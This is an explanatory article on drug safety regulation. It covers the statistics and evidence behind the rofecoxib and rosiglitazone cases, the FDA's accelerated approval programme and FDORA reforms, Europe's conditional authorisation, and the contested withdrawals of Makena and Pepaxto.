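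In 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted, by a narrow margin, that rofecoxib could return to the market. Merck never brought it back.

### Why small risks take so long to see

Suppose that the true rates are exactly the ones in APPROVe, so that the ratio of risks, *R*, is 1.92 however many patients take part. With few patients, chance can easily produce a ratio this large, or hide it. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios that the data can reasonably support. If *a* patients have an event on the drug and *b* have one on placebo, the interval runs approximately from

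*R* ÷ e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)) to *R* × e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)).

The width of the confidence interval depends on the number of events, and only indirectly on the number of patients. If the interval includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that the drug makes no difference.

| Patient-years in each group | Events on rofecoxib | Events on placebo | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
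| 500 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 0.57 to 6.54 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 7.8 | 0.81 to 4.57 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 15.6 | 1.04 to 3.55 |
| 3,200 | 48 | 25 | 1.19 to 3.12 |

The fractions are averages over many imaginary trials. The last row describes a trial about the size of APPROVe, and its interval almost matches the published one. The lower end of the interval rises above 1 at about 1,750 patient-years per group, but a real trial of that size would have only about a 50% chance of a statistically significant result.

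The arthritis trials were less informative because their patients were at lower risk. The typical comparison group had about 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. At that rate, a drug that doubles the risk would need about 8,300 patient-years in each group to reach the same borderline. VIGOR, by far the largest of the trials, had about 2,700 per group.

The estimated ratio is the same in every row of the table. Waiting for more data therefore makes a regulator more confident but exposes more patients if the drug is dangerous. American pharmacies dispensed about 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions in the 64 months it was on sale, or 1.67 million a month. If each prescription lasted a month and every user faced the extra risk found in APPROVe (0.72 events per 100 patient-years), the drug caused about 1,000 clotting events a month.

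### Was the danger visible in 2000?

Jüni and colleagues tried to find out when the evidence against rofecoxib became strong enough to act on. They pooled 18 randomised trials of the drug in arthritis and back pain, adding them in the order their data became available and recalculating the combined result each time. Before the VIGOR trial, the pool contained 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients, too few to show anything. VIGOR added 24, and the next trial brought the total to 44, when the excess on rofecoxib first became statistically significant. By the end of 2000 the relative risk of a heart attack was 2.30, with a confidence interval of 1.22 to 4.33. They concluded that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

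This analysis has weaknesses. VIGOR supplied almost half of the heart attacks in the pool at the end of 2000, so the result still depended heavily on a trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen. In the trials with a placebo group, the relative risk was 1.04, but its interval (0.34 to 3.12) included a threefold increase. The excess first became significant when the pool gained just four more heart attacks, and retesting after every trial makes a significant result by chance more likely. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, an article in an Australian medical journal, argued instead that there was no conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials before APPROVe.

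Patient records from Europe also give different answers. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reconstructs what a network of European databases would have shown at the time. By the third quarter of 2000, the heart attack rate on rofecoxib was 4.5 times the expected rate. This is about twice the ratio in the pooled trials, perhaps because doctors tended to give rofecoxib to older or sicker patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, which uses British records, found no significant association until the drug's third year on the market. Waiting for significance would have taken an extra year, even though the estimate barely changed, from 1.48 (interval 0.95 to 2.32) in the second year to 1.46 (interval 1.18 to 1.81) in the third.

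In September 2004 Merck explained that it was withdrawing rofecoxib because other treatments were available and the data raised questions about safety. Jüni and colleagues also pointed out that both reasons already applied at the end of 2000. The harm had not been proven by then, so this is a better argument for earlier action than a claim of proof, and it doesn't depend on exactly when the pooled result became significant.

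### How many people did rofecoxib harm?

The best-known estimate is from David Graham, an FDA drug-safety official, and colleagues. They used California records from Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan, to compare 8,143 patients who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with 31,496 similar patients who had not. The odds of these events were 1.59 times as high for people taking rofecoxib as for people taking celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug. In 2005 the team estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

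The team based this estimate on trial results rather than the Kaiser records, using a relative risk of 5 for high doses from VIGOR and 2 for standard doses from APPROVe. It applied these to national prescriptions and a background rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. The upper estimate is 1.59 times the lower one, and the higher background rate is 1.57 times the lower one, so almost the whole width of the range comes from uncertainty about the background rate. The range leaves out uncertainty about the relative risks, although the confidence interval in VIGOR ran from 1.68 to 20.

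High doses made up 17.6% of prescriptions. With relative risks of 5 at high doses and 2 at lower doses, the extra harm is proportional to 0.176 × (5 − 1) + 0.824 × (2 − 1), or 1.53. Using the lowest relative risks in the two trials' confidence intervals, 1.68 and 1.19, reduces the sum to 0.28 and the estimate from 88,000 cases to about 16,000. The two risks are unlikely to both be that low, and the real number could also be above 140,000. The rate of 1,000 events a month calculated from APPROVe gives about 64,000 over the drug's time on sale. Tens of thousands of cases seems a fair estimate, but the published range of 88,000 to 140,000 is less precise than it looks.

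The number of deaths is much less certain. Graham's team cited a national fatality rate of 44%, which would mean about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks but only about 10,000 deaths. APPROVe cannot resolve this disagreement because it recorded the same small number of deaths in each group.

### The missing heart attacks and the lawsuits

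The VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published the paper, and its editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. Including them raised the rofecoxib count to 20, against 4 in the comparison group, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00.

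The omission lowered the total and also changed which patients seemed to be at risk. Some patients in VIGOR should have been taking aspirin because of past heart trouble. This small group had 8 heart attacks on rofecoxib and none on naproxen. Among everyone else the published count was 9 against 4, a difference that could easily be chance, so the danger seemed confined to patients with a known heart problem. All three missing heart attacks were in this second group. Adding them made the count 12 against 4, a threefold difference that still fell just short of statistical significance.

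The smaller count of heart attacks ran only to 10 February 2000. The later data added about 383 patient-years to each group, with three heart attacks on rofecoxib and none on naproxen. The researchers defended the earlier cut-off date, but the journal's editors repeated their criticism in 2006. The editors had also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

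The editors had seen the three heart attacks in data that the FDA released in 2001, but assumed that they had happened too late to be included in the paper. They learned otherwise from an internal memorandum that plaintiffs' lawyers had subpoenaed. The lawsuits had begun almost as soon as Merck withdrew the drug. By early November 2004, lawyers for patients counted at least 700 cases and Merck about 300, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. Merck won some of the early trials and lost others before agreeing to settle most of the American claims. It denied wrongdoing throughout. Heinley (2006) called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" in a letter from the company, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*.

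Lawsuits can force a company to disclose what it knew, but usually only after people have been harmed. Congress tried to make earlier action possible with the 2007 law, which lets the FDA order safety trials of approved drugs. If the FDA had had that power in 2001, it could have ordered Merck to run a heart-safety trial against placebo instead of waiting for a polyp trial to finish.

### Rosiglitazone

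In 2007 Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, and Kathy Wolski pooled earlier trials of rosiglitazone (Avandia) and reported more heart attacks among patients who took it. According to NEJM's *FDA Removes Restrictions on Avandia* (2013), their meta-analysis was the first to raise the possibility that the drug increased the risk of heart attack and cardiovascular death. GSK had earned $3.2 billion from the drug in 2006.

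GSK was already running RECORD, a long trial to measure heart safety directly. GSK gave the FDA the data in August 2009, and six months later the agency was still reviewing them, according to the FDA's *Ongoing review of Avandia (rosiglitazone) and cardiovascular safety* (2010). On 23 September 2010, more than three years after the meta-analysis, the agency announced it would restrict the drug. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a special programme, and ordinary retail pharmacies could no longer supply it. Europe banned the drug, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine.

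The Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group independent of GSK, then re-examined RECORD. The main worry was whether the original researchers had classified the heart attacks, strokes and deaths correctly, so Duke's reviewers judged the events again. They found no significant difference between rosiglitazone and two standard diabetes medicines, metformin and a sulfonylurea, in the combined risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, according to The Medical Letter's *Rosiglitazone (Avandia) Unbound*. Patients on rosiglitazone had more heart attacks, but MDedge, a medical news service, reported that this difference was not significant either.

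Most of the FDA's advisers recommended easing the restrictions in June 2013, and the agency agreed on 25 November. It said the RECORD results "do not confirm the signal" from the 2007 meta-analysis (quoted in American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). The enrolment rules had lasted three years and two months. The only remaining condition was that manufacturers train doctors on what was known about the heart risk. The FDA removed it in December 2015, after the companies had done the training and no new safety problem had appeared, according to the FDA (2015).

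Failing to confirm a risk doesn't show that it is zero, as the table above makes clear. RECORD also left out pioglitazone, the only other approved drug of the same type and the obvious alternative to rosiglitazone, so it did not address the choice many doctors faced between the two. *Risk of Bias in Systematic Reviews of Non-Randomized Studies*, which re-examined an earlier review of patient records, found that the pooled odds of a heart attack were 1.16 times as high on rosiglitazone as on pioglitazone. In the most reliable studies alone, the figure fell to 1.06, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.13. Heart failure remained more common on rosiglitazone.

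The FDA had ordered GSK to compare the two drugs directly in a trial called TIDE. The agency dropped that requirement in 2013, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA lifts some restrictions on diabetes drug Avandia*. So it closed the case without a randomised comparison of the two drugs patients were most likely to choose between.

### Evidence for an interim step and for a final one

The evidence about rofecoxib in early 2001 was strong enough for an interim step such as a prominent warning, a limit on high doses or a compulsory trial. Even if officials had thought there was only a one-in-four chance that rofecoxib, rather than naproxen, explained the VIGOR result, waiting would have led to about 250 expected clotting events a month at the rate calculated from APPROVe. Nobody could have known that rate in 2001, but VIGOR suggested a higher one for high doses. Most patients could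 have switched to another painkiller, and those with no good alternative could have kept taking rofecoxib with a warning.

Permanent withdrawal was harder to justify at that point. The FDA could have argued that rofecoxib was no longer shown to be safe, but Merck could have used a hearing to argue for the naproxen explanation, which no trial had yet ruled out. APPROVe later ruled it out, but the 2005 panel still split almost evenly over whether the drug could return. Part of the reason may be that, as Merck insisted, no other medicine worked for some patients. Those patients could be better off with the drug despite the evidence that it caused harm.

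The FDA's 2010 decision to restrict rosiglitazone was defensible, even though the agency later reversed it. The agency then had a worrying meta-analysis and a heart-safety trial whose classification of events was in dispute, and patients had other diabetes drugs. The restriction left some access to the drug and could be undone, which a regulator should want when the evidence may still change. The European ban was based on much the same uncertain evidence but left patients with no access.

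However, lifting a restriction does not restore the earlier situation. AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions, but Most Find Action Moot* (2013) reports that by the time the FDA lifted the restrictions on rosiglitazone (Avandia), most people in the field thought the decision made little practical difference. A sponsor that expects this has good reason to fight an interim restriction as hard as a permanent one.

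An early alarm can also interrupt the research needed to settle the question. In December 2004, after a trial of celecoxib stopped because of heart problems, researchers halted ADAPT, a separate trial on preventing Alzheimer's disease. Nissen (2006), the cardiologist who later raised the alarm about rosiglitazone, argued that stopping ADAPT early left data nobody could interpret reliably. Early results had hinted that naproxen, one of the drugs in the trial, might increase heart risk, whereas Merck had claimed after VIGOR that naproxen reduced it. A regulator that restricts a drug because of an uncertain warning should therefore also require the study that could confirm or refute the warning, and set a date for reviewing the restriction.

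### Drugs that came back

Some drugs have returned after leaving the market. The maker of alosetron, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, withdrew it because of dangerous bowel complications, and it later came back with tight restrictions on who could take it. Gemtuzumab ozogamicin, a leukaemia drug, left the market after a confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit and raised concerns about deaths, and it returned at a lower dose. Rosiglitazone's restrictions, by contrast, ended because the FDA changed its reading of the evidence, with no change to the drug or its dose.

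## How does accelerated approval deal with unfinished evidence?

Rofecoxib and rosiglitazone both had ordinary approvals, so the FDA had no agreed date for reviewing either drug again. Under accelerated approval, the agency approves a drug knowing that its real benefit is unproven and requires the sponsor to finish gathering the evidence while the drug is on sale. The FDA created the programme by regulation in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997. Its record is a good test of whether a regulator can release a product on incomplete evidence and withdraw it if the remaining evidence is unfavourable.

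### From surrogate to full approval

A drug qualifies only if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition and offers something that existing treatments do not. The sponsor usually has to show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as a blood test or scan that stands in for a benefit patients would feel. The FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) gives examples such as sputum that no longer contains tuberculosis bacteria and a rise in haemoglobin in people with sickle cell disease. A sponsor can also rely on an early benefit to patients. For boys with a rare brain disease, the FDA accepted two years of survival without major disability and required longer follow-up after approval.

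Accelerated approval has the same legal standards for safety and effectiveness as ordinary approval. The extra uncertainty is whether the surrogate predicts the benefit, and the FDA has to judge whether it is "reasonably likely" to do so. Blood pressure is reliable enough as a surrogate to support ordinary approval, because many different drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. By contrast, a lower temperature after a fever-reducing drug doesn't show whether the infection is getting better. Some plausible surrogates have failed, such as HDL ("good") cholesterol, because drugs that raised it did not protect the heart as researchers expected.

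Surrogates save the most time in diseases that progress slowly. The FDA expects newly diagnosed patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, to live a median of seven to ten years. In January 2026 it proposed accepting a faster measure, the absence of cancer cells in a test that can detect one in 100,000 cells, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA outlines draft policy on MRD, complete response for accelerated approvals*. Two research groups had linked this result to longer progression-free survival, the time before a cancer worsens or the patient dies. But progression-free survival is often a surrogate too, so this evidence alone does not show that patients live longer.

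Once the FDA grants accelerated approval, the label must describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit, and the sponsor must send its advertising to the agency in advance. The sponsor must also run a confirmatory trial, which normally measures the benefit directly in the same disease, although cancer trials often enrol patients at an earlier stage. Sometimes a single trial supports both the accelerated approval, with an early result on the surrogate, and its confirmation, with a later result on survival. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the drug to ordinary approval. If it does not, the agency may withdraw the approval but is not legally required to.

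Tudriqev, a melanoma treatment that the FDA approved in August 2026, is at the start of this process. Tumours shrank in 24.2% of the 91 patients in its main trial, according to Asianet Newsable's *Replimune's First Commercial Drug Arrives*. With so few patients, the true response rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 34%. The confirmatory trial is under way, but complete survival data are not due until 2030, and the sponsor, Replimune, expects its current cash to last only into early 2027.

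Most accelerated approvals of cancer drugs rest on single-arm trials, in which every patient takes the drug. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, found that 161 of the 230 accelerated approvals the FDA granted for cancer up to August 2025 relied on such trials. More than half of the 161 relied on trials with fewer than 100 patients. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so doctors can credit the drug when they do. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how long the patients would have lived on another treatment.

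A simple model shows how a drug can shrink tumours without helping the average patient. Suppose that a fraction *r* of patients respond, that each responder lives *a* months longer, and that side effects shorten the average patient's life by *b* months. The average gain is then

*r* × *a* − *b*.

In a hypothetical example, responders gain four months and side effects take one month from every patient. A drug with a 45% response rate then adds 0.8 months on average, while one with a 22.5% response rate takes away 0.1. These response rates are close to real ones. Du and colleagues looked at 23 withdrawn approvals and found a pooled response rate of 22.5% in the 16 that had failed to show a benefit and 45.1% in the other 7. Response rates are still a poor guide to any single drug, since nearly a third of the drugs that converted to ordinary approval had rates below 30%.

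### Overdue trials

Sponsors have always had to run confirmatory trials with "due diligence". The original rules made failure to do so a ground for withdrawal, according to FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence* (2025). But the law did not explicitly let the FDA require that a trial start before approval, and when a trial fell behind schedule, the agency could agree to new dates.

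In September 2022 the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, who audits the FDA, reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications granted accelerated approval still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104 (34%), at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and a few were more than five years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

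Approval can slow a trial. Once a drug is on sale, patients can get it from their doctors, and many will not join a trial that might give them a placebo. Sponsors also have commercial reasons not to hurry.

Removing a drug could be slow even after its trial had failed. A sponsor that refused to give up its approval could ask for a public hearing. In 2022 the maker of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, was waiting for the FDA to schedule one.

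### What FDORA changed

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a spending bill, lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that the agency had already demanded this of some companies, so the law partly made an existing practice explicit.

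By the day of approval, the FDA must also set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets, the study protocol and a completion date. Sponsors report their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA publishes what they report. Failing to conduct the trial with due diligence, or to file the reports on time, is now a prohibited act under federal drug law. The government can respond with an injunction or a prosecution, so the FDA has a way to penalise a slow sponsor without taking the drug from patients.

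The FDA explained how it would use the power over timing in a second draft, the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). It generally intends to treat a trial as under way if the trial meets three conditions:

1. its target completion date is consistent with diligent and timely work;
2. the sponsor's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time;
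3. it has begun to enrol patients.

If a trial that must be under way does not qualify as under way, the agency does not intend to approve the drug until the sponsor fixes the problem. If it expects patients to be especially hard to recruit or keep after approval, it may want the trial fully enrolled before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for a drug against an infection that has not yet broken out, because a trial cannot run without patients.

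The second condition matters most, because a sponsor could enrol one patient and claim to have begun. The FDA therefore also looks at how fast patients are joining and how many sites are open, but it still has to predict how the trial will go once the drug is on sale. A missed benchmark does not automatically block approval, because the agency will consider the sponsor's reasons for the delay and its plan to catch up.

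### The expedited withdrawal procedure

FDORA also rewrote the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals. The FDA can use it on any of four grounds: the sponsor did not conduct a required study with due diligence, a required study failed to verify the drug's benefit, other evidence demonstrates that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective, or the sponsor spread false or misleading advertising. Under the second ground, one failed trial is enough, whereas an ordinary withdrawal requires a wider review of old and new evidence.

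The law lists what the FDA must offer the sponsor and the public. The December 2024 draft puts these steps in order and adds two at the beginning:

1. The FDA centre that approved the drug discusses its concerns with the sponsor, which can agree to give up the approval at this point.
2. The centre generally asks an advisory committee, in public, whether the drug meets a ground for withdrawal.
3. The centre sends the sponsor a written notice that proposes withdrawal and explains why.
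4. The FDA publishes the proposal in the Federal Register and takes public comments, normally for 30 days.
5. The sponsor, normally within the same 30 days, files a written appeal or asks for a meeting with the commissioner or a designee. It can also request an advisory committee if none has yet considered the matter.
6. The centre can answer the appeal, and any meeting takes place after the written exchange.
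7. The commissioner or designee decides, and the FDA publishes the decision with a summary of the public comments and its response to them.

The withdrawal procedure replaces a formal hearing with a written appeal and a meeting. The commissioner's designee must have taken no part in the proposal to withdraw and must not work under anyone who did, apart from the commissioner. The sponsor should rely on the evidence the advisory committee saw, unless newer evidence was not reasonably available then, so it cannot easily hold back an analysis for the appeal. A decision to withdraw normally takes effect immediately.

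If the agency finds a ground for withdrawal, it does not normally intend to discuss in detail the sponsor's arguments for keeping the drug approved anyway. The commissioner generally intends to withdraw the approval unless the circumstances are unusual.

But the draft sets no deadline for the centre to begin the withdrawal process or for the appeal decision in step 7. Months or years can pass between a failed trial and step 3, and the drug remains approved throughout. The FDA had used the new statutory procedure against Pepaxto, a myeloma drug, before it published the draft.

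Neither draft appeared to be final as of early October 2026. The web page for FDA's *Accelerated Approval* (2024), the December document, was still labeled "Draft" in April 2026, and the page for FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) had the same label in May. Once final, the December draft will replace the passages on accelerated approval in the agency's 2014 guidance, according to Keller and Heckman's *A Quick Take on FDA's New Draft Accelerated Approval Guidance*. The statute already binds the FDA and sponsors, but the 30-day periods and the three conditions for considering a trial under way are only recommendations.

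### How the approvals turned out

The fullest count of the programme's results is *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, by Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who worked for the drug company Amgen and used the FDA's public data. By the end of 2021, 139 of the 278 accelerated approvals had converted to ordinary approval, after a median of 3.2 years. Sponsors or the FDA had withdrawn 32, and 107 were still waiting for a confirmatory trial or the FDA's review of one.

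*US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) covers only uses outside cancer. Du and colleagues followed cancer drugs approved on single-arm trials, and Asianet Newsable cites a 2024 analysis of all cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017.

| Approvals counted | Status as of | Total | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
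|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1992–2001 | End of 2021 | 52 | 44 (85%) | 6 (12%) | 2 (4%) |
| All, 2002–2011 | End of 2021 | 59 | 44 (75%) | 12 (20%) | 3 (5%) |
| All, 2012–2021 | End of 2021 | 167 | 51 (31%) | 14 (8%) | 102 (61%) |
| Non-cancer, 1992–2018 | January 2022 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 4 (7%) | 10 (18%) |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 | More than five years after approval | Not given | 63% | 22% | 15% |
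| Cancer, single-arm trials, 1992–2025 | August 2025 | 161 | 71 (44%) | 23 (14%) | 67 (42%) |

The rows with many unresolved approvals provide little evidence of how often accelerated approvals succeed. In the groups with longer follow-up, which are more informative, 63% to 85% of approvals converted and 7% to 22% were withdrawn. Beakes-Read and colleagues claim that trials confirm the benefit "in a vast majority of cases." That is roughly fair for the 171 approvals that have reached an outcome, of which 139 (81%) converted, but not for all 278, of which only half had converted.

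Withdrawal used to take much longer than conversion. The median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years for drugs approved from 1992 to 2001 and 9.7 years for those approved from 2002 to 2011. For the following decade it was only 3.5 years, which Beakes-Read and colleagues call a significant improvement. Some of that improvement must be an artifact of ending the count in 2021. A drug approved in 2018 was counted as withdrawn only if it lost its approval within four years, so the decade's slowest withdrawals are missing. The same bias affects the median conversion time, which fell from about four years to 2.3.

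Slow withdrawals had more time to appear in the 2025 cancer figures. Du and colleagues found that the 23 withdrawals took a mean of 5.0 years, ranging from 1.3 to 10.1 years. Sixteen followed a failed confirmatory trial. In the other cases, two sponsors could not enrol enough patients, two drugs raised safety concerns, and three sponsors did not supply the required data.

Failed trials outside cancer had weaker consequences. Nine confirmatory trials, covering eight of Omae and colleagues' 57 indications, did not verify a benefit. Only one of the eight lost its approval for that reason. The FDA withdrew dalfopristin/quinupristin, an antibiotic combination for a resistant infection, 11 years and 4 months after approving it. Three indications converted to regular approval because other trials succeeded. The tuberculosis drug rifapentine also converted, on evidence that it was equivalent to the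 comparison drug rather than better. The other three, including Makena, had not converted by January 2022. Five of the nine failed trials were unpublished, which left doctors less able to judge the drugs.

### Is the trade worth it?

Defenders of the programme argue that some failures are worth accepting to get good drugs to dying patients sooner. Beakes-Read and colleagues' averages allow a rough comparison for the 111 drugs approved before 2012. The 88 that converted to full approval were on sale for an average of about 4.75 years before that, or 418 drug-years. The 18 that failed were on sale for an average of about 9.6 years, or 172 drug-years. So patients had about 2.4 years of access to drugs that later earned full approval for every year of access to drugs that never did.

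The comparison makes the programme look better than it was if drugs converted to regular approval without helping patients, and it doesn't account for how many people took each drug. Some sponsors also withdrew drugs for commercial reasons rather than because they failed. The comparison still suggests that faster withdrawals would help most. If the 18 withdrawals had taken 3.5 years each, their total would have been 63 drug-years instead of 172, and patients would have kept all their early access to the drugs that worked.

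*Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes late or unfinished confirmatory trials as a major complaint about the programme. Beakes-Read and colleagues reply that the problem cases are outliers. They set aside the 77 unresolved approvals that were less than 3.2 years old and examined the other 30. They considered 22 of these on time, but only 10 were keeping to their original schedule, and the FDA had accepted new dates for the other 12. The Inspector General measured lateness against the original dates, which explains much of the difference in tone between the Inspector General's account and that of Beakes-Read and colleagues.

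Some of the new dates were justified. Three followed disruption from the COVID-19 pandemic, and in four cancer trials the disease progressed more slowly than expected, so researchers had to wait for enough events to analyse. A regulator that treated every late trial as a violation would sometimes punish sponsors because their patients did well. But when a regulator allows a delay, for whatever reason, the drug stays on sale with the central question unanswered.

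The FDA also got sponsors to withdraw approvals without formal proceedings. Staff in its cancer centre call an approval "dangling" when the drug remains on the market although a confirmatory trial did not show a benefit. Discussions with the agency led sponsors to withdraw four of these approvals in 2020 and 2021. In April 2021 an advisory committee reviewed six in public, and sponsors withdrew four more that year. This is decent evidence that public scrutiny can lead sponsors to withdraw approvals before Congress gives the regulator new powers, though the sponsors that did so probably had the weakest cases.

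FDORA has not ended the delays. In August 2025, more than two and a half years after it passed, 18 of the 67 unresolved cancer approvals in Du and colleagues' study (27%) were past the deadline for their confirmatory trials. Many had probably received approval before the new rules existed, so it is too early to judge the law by them. The FDA also gave 55 of the 161 approvals more than five years for the trial, so patients can wait years for the results even when a sponsor meets its deadline.

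The other dispute is over what counts as confirmation. Of the 161 single-arm approvals, the FDA told sponsors to measure overall survival in 39 (24%) and progression-free survival in 45. In 31 it asked for the response rate, the same kind of measure that had supported the early approval, and in 42 it named no endpoint. Of the 69 conversions to regular approval with available data, 54 rested on a randomised trial and 15 on single-arm evidence again. The evidence for those 15 came from more patients or longer follow-up, but it did not show that patients lived longer than they would have on another treatment.

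Omae and colleagues found the same pattern outside cancer. In HIV, 39 of the 52 confirmatory trials used a laboratory measure. The case for using virus levels is much stronger than the case for tumour shrinkage. The FDA first accepted 24 weeks of low virus levels as a surrogate and then 48 weeks as confirmation, and the amount of virus in the blood has since been validated as a predictor of how well HIV treatment works. A further surrogate can therefore be adequate confirmation if independent evidence links it to the outcome patients care about. In cancer, however, Du and colleagues report that most pooled analyses of trials have found only a weak correlation between surrogates and overall survival.

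Some critics now think the FDA uses accelerated approval too little. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a July 2026 JAMA study, which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were ordinary approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints. These approvals rest on measures similar to those used in accelerated approval but don't require a confirmatory trial. If the FDA makes accelerated approval stricter while leaving this route open, sponsors have a reason to seek ordinary approval instead.

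### Europe's one-year authorisation

The European Union has a similar programme with a different default. On the advice of the European Medicines Agency, the European Commission can grant a conditional marketing authorisation to a drug that addresses an unmet medical need but lacks complete data. The drug's known benefits must outweigh its risks, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the drug sooner must outweigh the risk from the incomplete data.

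The authorisation lasts one year. To renew it, the company must apply at least six months before it expires and report on the studies it still owes. The agency's scientific committee then reassesses the balance of benefits and risks. If the company does not apply, the authorisation lapses, whereas an American accelerated approval continues until the sponsor gives it up or the FDA acts.

However, the European default applies only if the company fails to apply for renewal on time. If it does apply on time, the authorisation remains valid until the Commission decides. Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received its conditional authorisation in 2014 and had it renewed each year. In September 2023, the committee recommended against another renewal. The company asked for a re-examination, the Commission sent the question back to the committee, and the authorisation did not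 end until March 2025, about 18 months after the first negative opinion.

Annual renewal can also become routine. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the programme's first ten years, from 2006 to 2016, and counted 30 conditional authorisations. Of these, 11 had become standard authorisations, companies had given up 2 for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. The authorities had revoked none. A yearly deadline guarantees that someone looks at the evidence again, and the company must ask for more time, so the regulator does not have to start a case. Removing an unproven drug still depends on the regulator being willing to refuse renewal.

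## How long does a contested withdrawal take?

The FDA took about four years to remove Makena after a large trial found no benefit, and about two and a half years to remove Pepaxto. The dispute over Tavneos was still open in November 2026, sixteen months after the agency first questioned the sponsor about its trial. The FDA cannot use the expedited withdrawal procedure against Tavneos because the drug has ordinary approval, not the accelerated approval that Makena and Pepaxto had.

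### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature birth. It received accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. About 37% of those given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The trial had not shown that the drug made babies healthier, so the sponsor had to run another trial.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women and gave Makena to two-thirds of them and a placebo to the rest. The results came out in March 2019. In the Makena group, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% in the placebo group. Among the babies, 5.6% in the Makena group died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group. Neither difference was close to statistical significance.

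Covis, which owned Makena by the time of the hearing, argued that PROLONG had enrolled the wrong women. More than three-quarters of them lived outside the United States, and their risk of preterm birth was much lower than that of the women in the first trial, where 31% of the placebo group had given birth before 35 weeks. Covis wanted the drug to stay available to women at high risk while it ran another trial.

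This argument has some merit, because a drug can't prevent many early births among women who rarely have them. But PROLONG was large enough to make an effect like the original one unlikely. In the first trial, Makena cut births before 35 weeks by about a third, a risk ratio of 0.67. The 95% confidence interval in PROLONG was 0.71 to 1.26, which just excludes 0.67. FDA staff also looked for a benefit among American women and women at higher risk, and found no convincing evidence of one.

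An advisory committee first considered the result in October 2019 and favoured withdrawal by 9 votes to 7. The FDA proposed withdrawal a year later. It held a hearing two years after that, in October 2022, where a second panel voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. The final order came in April 2023. In *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, the lawyers Tobolowsky and Butler (2024) count 30 months from proposal to order. At the time, the law promised the sponsor an informal hearing but did not specify how or when to hold it.

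### Pepaxto

In February 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma drug, for patients who had already tried at least four other treatments. It based the approval on the share of patients who responded in a single-arm trial and how long their responses lasted. The sponsor, the Swedish company Oncopeptides, then compared Pepaxto with pomalidomide, an established myeloma drug, in a randomised trial. Patients in both groups also took the steroid dexamethasone.

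Pepaxto did not delay the cancer's progress in the company's preplanned analysis, and patients on it seemed to die sooner, with a median survival of 19.7 months compared with 25.0 months on pomalidomide. The FDA warned the public in July 2021. The evidence of harm was inconclusive, since the relative risk of death was 1.10 with a confidence interval of about 0.85 to 1.44. But the company had to show a benefit, and this trial did not.

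Oncopeptides stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in October 2021 and agreed to give up the approval. In January 2022 it decided to keep the approval, but it did not resume sales. An FDA advisory committee voted 14 to 2 in September 2022 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. The expedited withdrawal procedure became law that December, and the FDA first used it on 7 July 2023.

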